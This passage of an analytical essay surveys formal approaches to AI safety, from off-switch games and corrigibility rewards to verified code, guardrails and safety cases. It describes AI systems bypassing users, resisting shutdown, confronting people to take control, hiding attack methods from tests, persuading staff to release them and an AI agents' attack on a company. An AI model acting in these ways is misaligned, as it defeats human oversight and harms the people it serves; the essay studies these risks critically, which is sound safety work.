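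Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a related objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to ask them anything. This may be fine if what it has learned is true. A comment on the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* imagines a robot convinced that a woman loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the robot attributes this to a bias against admitting her real preference.

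An agent may also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the joking example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. This AI has a reason to ask people about the colour, but not whether they want paperclips.

Assistance games might still produce safe systems, and researchers have begun to apply them to larger problems. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), AssistanceZero gave effective help in the computer game Minecraft, where the player could have any of more than 10^400 possible goals. This is evidence that a machine can assist people without knowing their goal in advance, but not that it will defer to them when its model is wrong.

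### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, dropped this assumption and found that the robot may not defer to the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

In one example, a user wants to delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

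| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1. They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The payoffs are then 3 and −1 for legacy code and 0 and 5 for modern code, an average of 1.75. The assistant bypasses her whenever it has legacy code, and a quarter of the time it runs code that she would have stopped if she had known the code type.

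If the assistant could tell her the code type, she could allow only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. In other examples, however, the robot defers less often after the human becomes better informed, or after the robot gains one extra message it can send. In the optimal plans, these changes never lower the average payoff, so a system can become more useful to people while giving them fewer chances to stop it. An AGI would probably know many things that it couldn't fully explain to its operators.

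### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids most of these difficulties by making deference part of the goal. "Corrigible" here means willing to accept correction and shutdown. The agent receives separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. This first score has so much weight that no combination of gains in telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task can make up for failing to wait.

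The agent therefore always waits, whatever it knows and however often people err. The proof is sound for a single decision, but it mostly restates what the designers chose to reward. The robot with the old papers would still defer to an owner who was wrong 90% of the time, even though waiting would then be worth 8 − 12 × 0.9 = −2.8.

The paper proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, or benefit them without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit on average, it assumes that people switch the agent off whenever their evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown has a non-negative value on average. The second assumption might fail for a machine that keeps a patient breathing.

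The paper extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and whose scores are slightly wrong because they were learned. In this version, the safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score available in one step. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step ahead compared with the same reward now. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight, while the largest total is more than four times that weight, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead, so the multi-step theorem as stated doesn't cover a far-sighted AGI.

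### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AGI would take control from people. His agent earns a reward r at every step while it runs. Under human control, it faces a probability h of permanent shutdown at each step. It can instead confront people, which always succeeds, costs C once and ends the risk of shutdown. The agent's gain from confronting people is

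Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − h))

The first two terms give the value of taking over, and the last gives the value of staying under control. For example, if r = 1, γ = 0.99 and h = 1%, taking over is worth 99 − C and staying under control is worth 50.25, so taking over is worth more whenever C is below 48.75.

The paper's first theorem is that an aligned AGI never confronts people. Saklakov represents alignment as a built-in penalty for harming people or seizing power, and includes it in C. He assumes that C is infinite, or at least "so large that Δ is always negative". He concludes that Δ is negative and that a reward-maximising agent will therefore cooperate.

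But he assumed that Δ is negative. The theorem therefore shows only that an agent won't confront people if doing so always makes it worse off and it never does anything that makes it worse off. This is true, but it doesn't show how to build or recognise such an agent.

The penalty also protects people only if the system applies it to the right actions. An AGI could gain control gradually by persuading its operators to trust it, without ever doing anything its reward function classifies as confrontation. A system that never seizes power can still harm people, for example by giving a patient the wrong drug.

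### When the penalty is too small

Saklakov's other results are more informative because they show what happens when the penalty is finite. For an agent with γ = 0.99 and r = 1, his formula gives the following.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Cost of confrontation, C | Gain from confrontation, Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 47.75 |
| 1% | 48 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 50 | −1.25 |
| 10% | 50 | 39.8 |

In this model, a penalty that is slightly too small does not deter the agent at all. With a penalty of 48, the agent gains only slightly from taking over, but it still takes over. Saklakov calls a gain significant only if it is at least 5% of the value of cooperating, but the agent would act on a smaller gain because it maximises its reward.

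The last row shows that a penalty large enough at one level of human caution may be too small at another. If people become more willing to use the off switch, Saklakov's agent gains less from cooperating and has more reason to choose confrontation, because it already knows its reward and can only lose from a shutdown. The robot in the off-switch game responds differently because it treats a shutdown as evidence that its plan was bad.

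The required penalty also grows as the agent gives more weight to the future. At γ = 0.99, a penalty above 98 is enough whatever the probability of shutdown, but at γ = 0.999 it has to exceed 998. No finite penalty is enough for every γ below 1.

Saklakov also claims that a misaligned agent will have a positive incentive to confront people under almost any reward function, which is a broader claim than his formula supports. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and an even chance of shutdown at each step loses by confronting people even when confrontation carries no penalty, because it gives up a reward now for a future that it hardly values.

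The second theorem adds people who can shut the AGI down before it acts. If both sides know that Δ is zero or more, Saklakov finds no stable peace, because people expect betrayal and shut the AGI down first. When Δ is exactly zero, this result depends on his tie-breaking rule, since the AGI would lose nothing by cooperating. If Δ is negative, peace is possible but not certain. People who merely suspect that the AGI is misaligned still have a reason to shut it down.

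They would therefore need to know Δ, and calculating it means working out the agent's best plan with and without confrontation. In the worst case, planning for an agent that can't observe everything is PSPACE-complete. A simple enough design might avoid that difficulty, but Saklakov doesn't supply a design or prove that a real system has the penalty his first theorem assumes.

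## Guaranteed Safe AI: an environment model, a specification and a verifier

Saklakov's formula is useful only to someone who knows what an AGI values. Another group of researchers, which includes Stuart Russell, would rather prove something about the effects of an AGI's actions than about its motives. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of approaches and gave it three parts: an environment model, which the paper calls a "world model", a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier gives other people a proof they can check that the specification is met, or a bound they can check on the probability of violating it.

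In the schema S, E ⊢ W, the model corresponds to E and the specification to W, though the specification may be much narrower than human welfare. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Ideally, society would decide how much risk is acceptable.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give this kind of assurance. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a clean record is limited evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of achieving the same record. The record may also stop being relevant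 if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

### One action, step by step

Suppose an AI runs a town's waterworks and proposes a dose of 2.0 mg of chlorine per litre.

The specification requires the level at every tap to stay between 0.2 mg, which is enough to kill germs, and 4 mg. In the environment model, the pump delivers within 5% of its set dose, and between 0.5 and 1.2 mg disappears in the pipes, depending on the weather and how long the water stands. For a set dose of 2.0 mg, the verifier calculates that the lowest possible level is 2.0 × 0.95 − 1.2 = 0.70 mg and the highest is 2.0 × 1.05 − 0.5 = 1.60 mg.

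| Proposed dose (mg per litre) | Lowest level at a tap | Highest level at a tap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | The calculation is the proof, and the pump applies the dose |
| 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.97 | No proof, because the level could fall below 0.2 |
| 4.5 | 3.08 | 4.23 | No proof, because the level could exceed 4 |

If there is no proof, the plant falls back on a dose that already has one. The dose of 1.4 mg might be fine on most days, but the verifier rejects it because the model is cautious.

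The proof doesn't depend on why the AI proposed the dose. The AI might be a neural network that nobody understands, or it might be trying to poison the town, and 2.0 mg would still be within the limits. But the specification covers only chlorine. If the dose changes the water's chemistry so that lead dissolves from old pipes, people may fall ill even though the proof is correct.

The model may also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include this in the guarantee. If the chance that the model fails is at most ε at each step, given that it has held so far, then a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step is an hour and ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year of 8,760 hours. The actual probability that the plant stays safe may be much higher than the proof guarantees.

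A monitor can help by comparing the readings from the taps with the model. Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of a self-driving car includes monitors that check the model's assumptions during the journey and switch to a backup system when an assumption fails. The backup assumes less about the road and has to meet a smaller set of core safety rules.

### From rough versions to strict ones

Few systems are as simple as a chlorine pump, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table lists some of the levels.

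| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | People's overall impressions of whether the system is safe (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts (7) |
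| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | A bound that the true probability of failure can't exceed (9) | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

The ranking doesn't account for how hard each level is to reach. A complete welfare condition would be at level 7 for specifications, and nobody has written one. The highest level for environment models is possible only for properties that don't depend on the world. Dennis and colleagues proved one such property, which holds for their robot's rule whatever its simulator predicts.

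The level below that is an environment model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues call this very ambitious because it would take so much computing. They expect systems to mix levels, for example by using a strict model of a sensor and a looser one of the people around it.

### What is inside the system and what is around it

The waterworks AI could run without the verifier, so the verifier is an external safety measure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this. They attribute the guarantee to the whole system of AI, software and hardware, and it doesn't matter to them how the AI itself was made.

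In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also want any deployed AGI to consist itself of "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that running it meets a specification. They don't expect this code to be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify. Instead, engineers would train a network to discover how to do a task, rewrite what it learned as ordinary code, prove that the code meets the specification, and run the code in place of the network.

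Tegmark and Omohundro argue that little would be lost by converting a neural network into verified code, because neural networks beat other software at learning, not at carrying out what they have learned. They point out that human brains are inscrutable too, yet scientists have written down rules for how objects fall. But people have written down rules for only part of what they know. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's face, for example, but nobody can write down how they do it. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to be about as intelligent as an AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which might be too late. They put more hope in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, with a second AI examining the first one's network. Nobody has yet converted a large language model into verified code by either method.

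Verified code would still leave the original network in existence, and anyone with a copy could run that instead. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that refuses to run anything without a proof, which they call "provably compliant hardware". It would work like this:

1. Someone loads a program onto a chip together with a proof.
2. A small checker, protected by the hardware, tests whether each step of the proof is valid and whether the conclusion is the specification for that chip.
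3. If so, the chip runs the program and remembers the result, so it has to check each program only once.
4. If not, the program doesn't run.

The same arrangement could control other machines. Tegmark and Omohundro consider terrorists who use an AGI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would require a proof that the design was harmless, the chips would require a proof for the software, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require one too, so the attack would have to get past every check. Sensors in the hardware would detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys it needs to operate. Further rules would set out who may change a specification and how, for instance by a vote.

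Tegmark and Omohundro compare hardware that checks proofs about programs to a law of nature, since a program could no more break its rules than travel faster than light. The comparison holds only for chips that contain the checker. Chips already in use will run any program, so they call for a global standard that binds every maker of powerful hardware. Existing secure chips, such as the Secure Enclave in Apple's products, protect keys and data but don't require proofs about the programs they run.

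Even so, this design comes closer to built-in safety than a verifier added to an opaque AI. To remove the safety, someone would need different chips as well as different software.

### Whether proof is the only way

Tegmark and Omohundro call their proposal the only path to a guaranteed solution, and they base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. By that theorem, one can derive from a set of axioms any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AGI may well find that way.

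The theorem supports a weaker claim than this. If there is no proof, the axioms allow some situation in which the property fails, but that situation may never arise. For example, the model of the waterworks allows 1.2 mg of chlorine to disappear in the pipes, but the actual loss may never exceed 0.9 mg. People may also fail to find a proof that exists because even the shortest one is too long.

A better argument in the paper is about trust. A deceptive AGI can manipulate people's beliefs and manufacture evidence, but it can't make a false theorem true. People who can check a proof therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote it. This is a good reason to prefer proofs where they are available, even if other ways of making an AGI safe also work.

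### Cheaper proofs

Finding proofs used to take so much expert labour that it looked like the main obstacle. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

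Since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, an AI can search for a proof by any method, including guesswork, and people only have to trust the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker that can check proofs in all of standard mathematics in time proportional to their length. In their summary, AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker".

They also explain that finding a halfway point in a proof might speed up the search. If a proof is a string of 40 binary symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. Splitting it at a halfway point into two parts of 20 symbols each leaves only about two million candidates in total. Good human mathematicians find such halfway points by intuition, and language models may learn to do the same.

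AI systems have quickly become better at proving theorems. In 2020, a program by OpenAI proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a standard collection, and in 2022 one by Meta proved 82.6%. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 program specifications, for which general-purpose language models had to write both the code and a proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean.

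In 2026 a team applied the method to software in everyday use. Nora Ammann of ARIA reports in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

That theorem is useful because a compressor that corrupts files could do great damage. But it would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. Someone has to notice this gap and add a condition that rules it out. The 2025 benchmark supplied the specifications, so its scores don't measure how well AI can write them.

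Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis for ARIA's programme from May 2026, that when proofs become easy to produce, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people inspect these, for example by presenting unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates conflict. But no small checker can establish that a specification expresses what people meant, so this work needs human judgement, or an AI that people have some other reason to trust.

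### Proofs about neural networks

The programs proved so far are ordinary code. A verifier can also examine a trained network directly, usually by replacing exact inputs with ranges. Suppose one unit of a network subtracts y from x and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Repeating this for every unit in every layer gives ranges for the final outputs. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for anything else, the network classifies every picture within the original ranges as a stop sign.

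The ranges are often too wide because the method does not track how quantities are related. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero. Modern verifiers track some of these relations. They also split the inputs into smaller ranges and repeat the calculation on each, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Researchers have compared such programs at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition since 2020. The networks in its recent test problems have ranged from 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Most of the properties checked require that small changes to an input don't change the result. A network that mistakes an ambulance for a taxi meets such a property if it makes the same mistake for every slightly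 altered version of the picture.

Large language models are hard to verify partly because they have many billions of parameters, but also because harm depends on more than their outputs. A verifier might prove that slightly different wording won't change a model's next word, since that depends only on the ranges of its output numbers. A proof that the model's advice won't hurt the person who follows it would need an environment model that includes that person.

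Networks that control physical equipment are more promising. Ammann's thesis favours certificates, which are mathematical functions whose existence implies that a system is safe. For example, suppose a controller halves the difference between a room's temperature and its target every minute. If the difference starts at 4 degrees, its square falls from 16 to 4 to 1. If this function, the square of the difference, falls in every state except the target, a room that starts within 4 degrees of the target will never be more than 4 degrees away. Nobody can write down such a function by hand for a complicated system, but a second network can learn one and a simpler program, the verifier, can check it, as with AI-generated proofs.

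### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme set out to put all the parts together. It began in 2024 with a plan for a "gatekeeper", a system that would let frontier AI act in the real world only with mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an archived list of projects and calls, lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as places to try it. The agency hoped that demonstrating the gatekeeper would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. In April 2025 nine teams were working on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

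The agency has since given up much of this plan. It had reserved £18m for a non-profit organisation that would train AI systems to use the programme's tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency stopped the process of selecting this organisation shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went towards better tools for modelling and proof.

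Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Its current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones will run to completion. ARIA is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals described an eight-week cycle in which teams build and verify something for six weeks, then an independent team spends a week trying to break it. The programme ends in late 2027.

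ARIA gives speed and politics as its reasons for the change and doesn't report that a gatekeeper failed technically. The change therefore isn't evidence that the original design is impossible, but it means that nobody has tried the design on a general system.

Cybersecurity suits proof unusually well because the environment is so simple. An attacker on a network can only send bits, and a proof can cover every sequence of bits. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme that produced partly verified flight software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break it. But the environment is this simple because ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs wouldn't prevent most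 of that cost.

DARPA also returned to the subject in February 2026 with CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, as Daigle reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026). DARPA complains that developers of current systems tack the reasoning onto a language model, which provides only weak assurance.

### An abstract program and a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish what follows from the rules of an abstract machine, but only observation can show that a program running on a real computer, which is a physical process, follows those rules. On this view, calling a running program "verified" confuses a proof about the abstract machine with evidence about the physical process.

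Fetzer's distinction is correct, and memory chips are a good example of why it matters. An attacker who reads one row of a chip very rapidly can flip bits in a neighbouring row that the program never touched. No proof about the program's instructions rules this out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

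Defenders of verification can answer that they prove programs correct relative to a description of the machine, which engineers can test separately. One description of a processor serves every program that runs on it, so engineers can test it extensively. But for many processors the only description is hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that come to light when two manufacturers interpret them differently. ARIA wants to extend proofs downwards, from the source code to the compiled program and then to the chip design, because an attacker can still operate in any layer below the proof.

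Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proof down to physics, with hardware whose compliance follows from a physical model. They list the necessary theory as an unsolved problem and admit that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device. Any such proof ultimately depends on a claim about matter that is based on experiment. Fetzer's argument therefore rules out certainty about a physical machine, but it allows very high confidence, such as engineers have in bridges.

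### Bodies and societies

Engineers trust their models of chips because they have spent years measuring chips. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that we have no comparably tested models for the threats people worry about most. Whether a new molecule is dangerous depends on what it does in a human body, and whether a message is dangerous depends on what people do after reading it. In his view, no model of biology or society is accurate and complete enough to support a strong proof about these effects.

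Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They note that even a perfect theory of physics doesn't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because this also depends on facts about human cells. They doubt that anyone can create a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. But they don't think the programme needs one, and they offer several ways to manage without it.

One way is to use a conservative model, which allows for anything people might do, as the lift proof allowed for any button presses. The waterworks proof still holds if residents open and close their taps whenever they like, because the limits on chlorine loss already cover standing water. The method fails for an AI that gives advice, because the model must allow for a reader doing something terrible with any advice, so no advice can be proved safe.

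Another way is to prove narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without a valid password, AI hardware that works only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain pathogens. The synthesiser needs no model of the body, because it can compare each order with a list of prohibited sequences, but it will still produce a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly argue that it isn't premature to work on proofs before anyone can specify "don't harm humans", because there are "huge wins" in things that are easy to specify. That is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't bring a guarantee of human welfare any closer.

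The guarantee can also include uncertainty about the model, as (1 − ε)^n does, but ε is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate it for a pump by counting how often the model has been wrong, but no such record exists for a society that contains an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say we should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

They also have two replies in principle. One is that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. But causing harm may take much less knowledge than preventing it. An arsonist needs to know only that a building will burn, while a fire engineer has to work out how the fire might spread and whether everyone can leave in time. An AI can also correct its mistakes as it carries out a plan, whereas a proof has to be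 right in advance.

The other reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people see what those beliefs are. This is true, and it is an advantage over training a system and hoping it is safe. But it doesn't answer Dickson's claim that a strong guarantee is unavailable. A critic can accept that every approach depends on assumptions and still conclude that nobody should promise a proof.

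### Estimating the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has developed a version that builds uncertainty into the environment model by using many theories of how the world works, each with a probability given the data. Working through every possible theory would take far too long, so a neural network learns to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability. Further training should make its results more accurate.

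In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed building Scientist AI on this basis. It would explain observations and answer questions, with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but it would have no goals to pursue in the world. It could help scientists directly, and it could act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is above a threshold.

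Much depends on how the guardrail combines its theories. Suppose it has three theories about an action and a threshold of 2%.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.2%, so the guardrail allows the action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more careful rule. The rule selects a cautious but still plausible theory, based on both how likely the theory is and how much harm it predicts. Here that would be theory C, and the guardrail would block the action. The drawback is that someone can imagine an alarming theory about almost anything. The AI does nothing if very unlikely theories count, but excluding them may mean ignoring the true one.

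Bengio's approach answers Dickson's objection better than a single model does, because the theories make different predictions where biology is poorly understood, and the estimate reflects those differences. But it doesn't provide a proof. The estimates approach the right values only with enough data and computation, and nobody can be sure how far a given network's estimates still are from those values. At least one of the theories must also be close to the truth. The guardrail needs a definition of harm too, though it may be able to use the word roughly as people do, with some uncertainty about borderline cases.

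Scientist AI would have a kind of built-in safety if used alone, because a system that only answers questions has no plan of its own for people to obstruct. Its answers could still hurt someone who acts on them. When it is used as a guardrail for another AI, it is an external safety measure.

### What developers offer instead

None of the companies that build the most capable AI systems claims to have proved them safe. At most they offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used safety cases. A safety case may contain proofs, but for AI most of the evidence comes from tests.

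In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes two lines of defence against an AI with harmful aims. The company tries to train the model not to have such aims, and it monitors the model and restricts what it can access in case the training fails. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

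The case for several layers is partly arithmetical. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail once in n² cases. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000. But an AI trying to get past them may find a method that works on both. If one attack in 200 gets past both this way, the combined failure rate is at least fifty times the calculated rate. Tests may not reveal this, because an AI that can tell when it is being tested can save the method for later.

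A proof could strengthen one of the layers. Some of ARIA's new projects aim to contain AI agents behind verified software, which would rule out certain kinds of escape however clever the agent is. The developer would still have to use tests to argue that the agent won't persuade an employee to let it out.

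## Machines whose own survival depends on not harming people

If a machine could not survive harming people, they wouldn't need a safeguard that it might outwit. Berdinsky and Ushakov (2026) claim to have specified such a machine in their June preprint, *Beyond Feedforward Networks*. Unlike Gewirth's agent, which would contradict itself by doing harm, theirs would be destroyed. It depends on an internal loop of signals, and they write that any action that harms a human breaks this loop, so the agent never selects it.

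### The loop and how they measure it

The agent has two parts. One holds its goals as a fixed list of numbers, the goal vector. For a power-grid controller, Berdinsky and Ushakov suggest an infinite weight on protecting life, 0.5 on limiting wear and 0.3 on keeping the power on. The other part represents the current situation. Signals pass from the goals to the situation and back, and a table of numbers called R describes what one round trip does to them. The health of the loop is then

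S = log(max(ρ, 1)) × C

This S is unrelated to the system description in the schema S, E ⊢ W. The number ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of R, which measures how strongly the loop amplifies a signal on each trip. C is the number of independent cycles in the connections that R describes. S is zero if there is no cycle or if the signal doesn't grow. Before acting, the agent works out how the action would change S and rejects any action that would lower S.

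According to Berdinsky and Ushakov, every harmful action lowers S "by construction" of the goal vector. But the formula for S depends only on R and doesn't include the goal vector, so replacing the goal of protecting life with the goal of ending it would not change S if R stayed the same. One of their programs stores a goal vector but never uses it.

### A phone that won't dim its screen

The preprint includes a short program for a phone's power manager. The program uses three nodes. The connections between the first and second have weights of 2 and 1.5, and those between the first and third have weights of 1 and 0.5. It multiplies this table of weights by itself to get R. ρ is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, and there is one cycle, so S is the natural logarithm of 3.5, or about 1.253.

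The program tests two actions, "safe_dim" and "harm_kill_gsm". The second cuts the phone's mobile connection. The figures below are hand calculations from the code, not results that Berdinsky and Ushakov report.

| Action | What the code does to the weights | ρ | Cycles | S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3.5 | 1 | 1.253 | – |
| "safe_dim" | Lowers the weight of 1 to 0.8 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.224 | Blocked |
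| "harm_kill_gsm" | Deletes the connections of 2 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Blocked |
| Any other name | Nothing | 3.5 | 1 | 1.253 | Safe |

The program blocks the harmful action only because a programmer wrote that an action with this name deletes two connections. The code doesn't work out what losing the phone signal would do to anyone. The program also blocks the safe action, because its rule rejects any fall in S, however small. An action the program has no entry for leaves the weights unchanged and passes as safe, even if it makes the battery overheat and catch fire. If the programmer had made "harm_kill_gsm" raise the weight of 1 to 1.2 instead, S would have risen to about 1.281 and the program would have approved the action.

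The programmer therefore writes the link between harm and self-destruction into the system. This makes the guarantee true by definition, in the same way that a component could be called kind because it is labelled "benevolence module".

A second program reads commands as text and applies a looser rule, blocking a command only if S would fall to zero or drop by more than 1. It looks for two groups of words, one including "hospital" and "connection" and the other including "battery" and "save_energy". If a command contains a word from each group, the program deletes two connections and S falls to zero. It therefore blocks an order to kill the hospital connection in order to save energy, as Berdinsky and Ushakov intend. But it also blocks "keep the hospital connection on and save battery", and it carries out "kill hospital connection" because that command doesn't mention energy. Berdinsky and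 Ushakov claim that their design is invulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that an AI reads, but an attacker could get a harmful command past this program by leaving out a word.

These programs are demonstrations, and a complete system might calculate an action's effect on the loop from its effect on people. It would need a model of its environment and a welfare condition, and the preprint provides neither. A designer who had both could directly program the machine with a rule to reject harmful actions. The loop would then be useful only if it made that rule harder to remove, because the machine couldn't run without it.

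### What happens when the loop breaks

Berdinsky and Ushakov's own example suggests that the machine can run without its safeguard loop. They describe an attack that weakens this loop in a power-grid controller, which then starts to treat disconnecting a hospital as a routine action. If the loop breaks completely, the controller carries on as "a reactive controller with no goal protection", even though they call this damage "computational suicide".

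To deal with this, they add a separate watchdog program. When S falls too low, the watchdog blocks the controller's actions, restores a saved copy of the weights, checks S again and lets the controller resume. This is an external safety measure, and it weakens the deterrent, because a machine that gets its loop back within the same session has lost little by breaking it. The watchdog also checks only the loop. If an attacker doubled every weight in the example controller, S would rise from about 1.39 to 2.77, and the watchdog would detect no problem.

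Berdinsky and Ushakov also claim to have machine-checked proofs. The one printed in full in the preprint, written in Lean, shows that S is positive if ρ is greater than 1 and C is at least 1. The proof is correct and takes only a few lines, because the logarithm of a number above 1 is positive and so is the product of two positive numbers. It doesn't involve actions, people or harm. Another theorem, printed without its proof, is about how much information certain loops integrate. For details of their safety guarantee, Berdinsky and Ushakov refer to a companion preprint. The verified results they list from it are that S is positive for any closed loop and that actions preserving the loop win out over actions that weaken it. Neither result implies that harming a person weakens the loop.

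The result about self-preservation may be a reason to worry. An agent that protects its loop has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, and hurting that person doesn't damage the loop unless a programmer has linked the loop to human welfare. Berdinsky and Ushakov see a further danger when many agents share messages. The combined S can exceed the sum of the separate ones, which they take as a sign of a collective agent that people may be unable to control. They propose slowing the messages from outside. The agents' own rule wouldn't prevent this, because it is triggered only when S falls.

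### Making someone else's distress the machine's own

Injury is bad for people without anyone programming it to be. In 2019, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his former student Kingson Man proposed that designers give machines a comparable vulnerability. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that the machine would treat some internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance. Good actions would steady these variables, and undesired ones would upset them. Damasio wants such a machine to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

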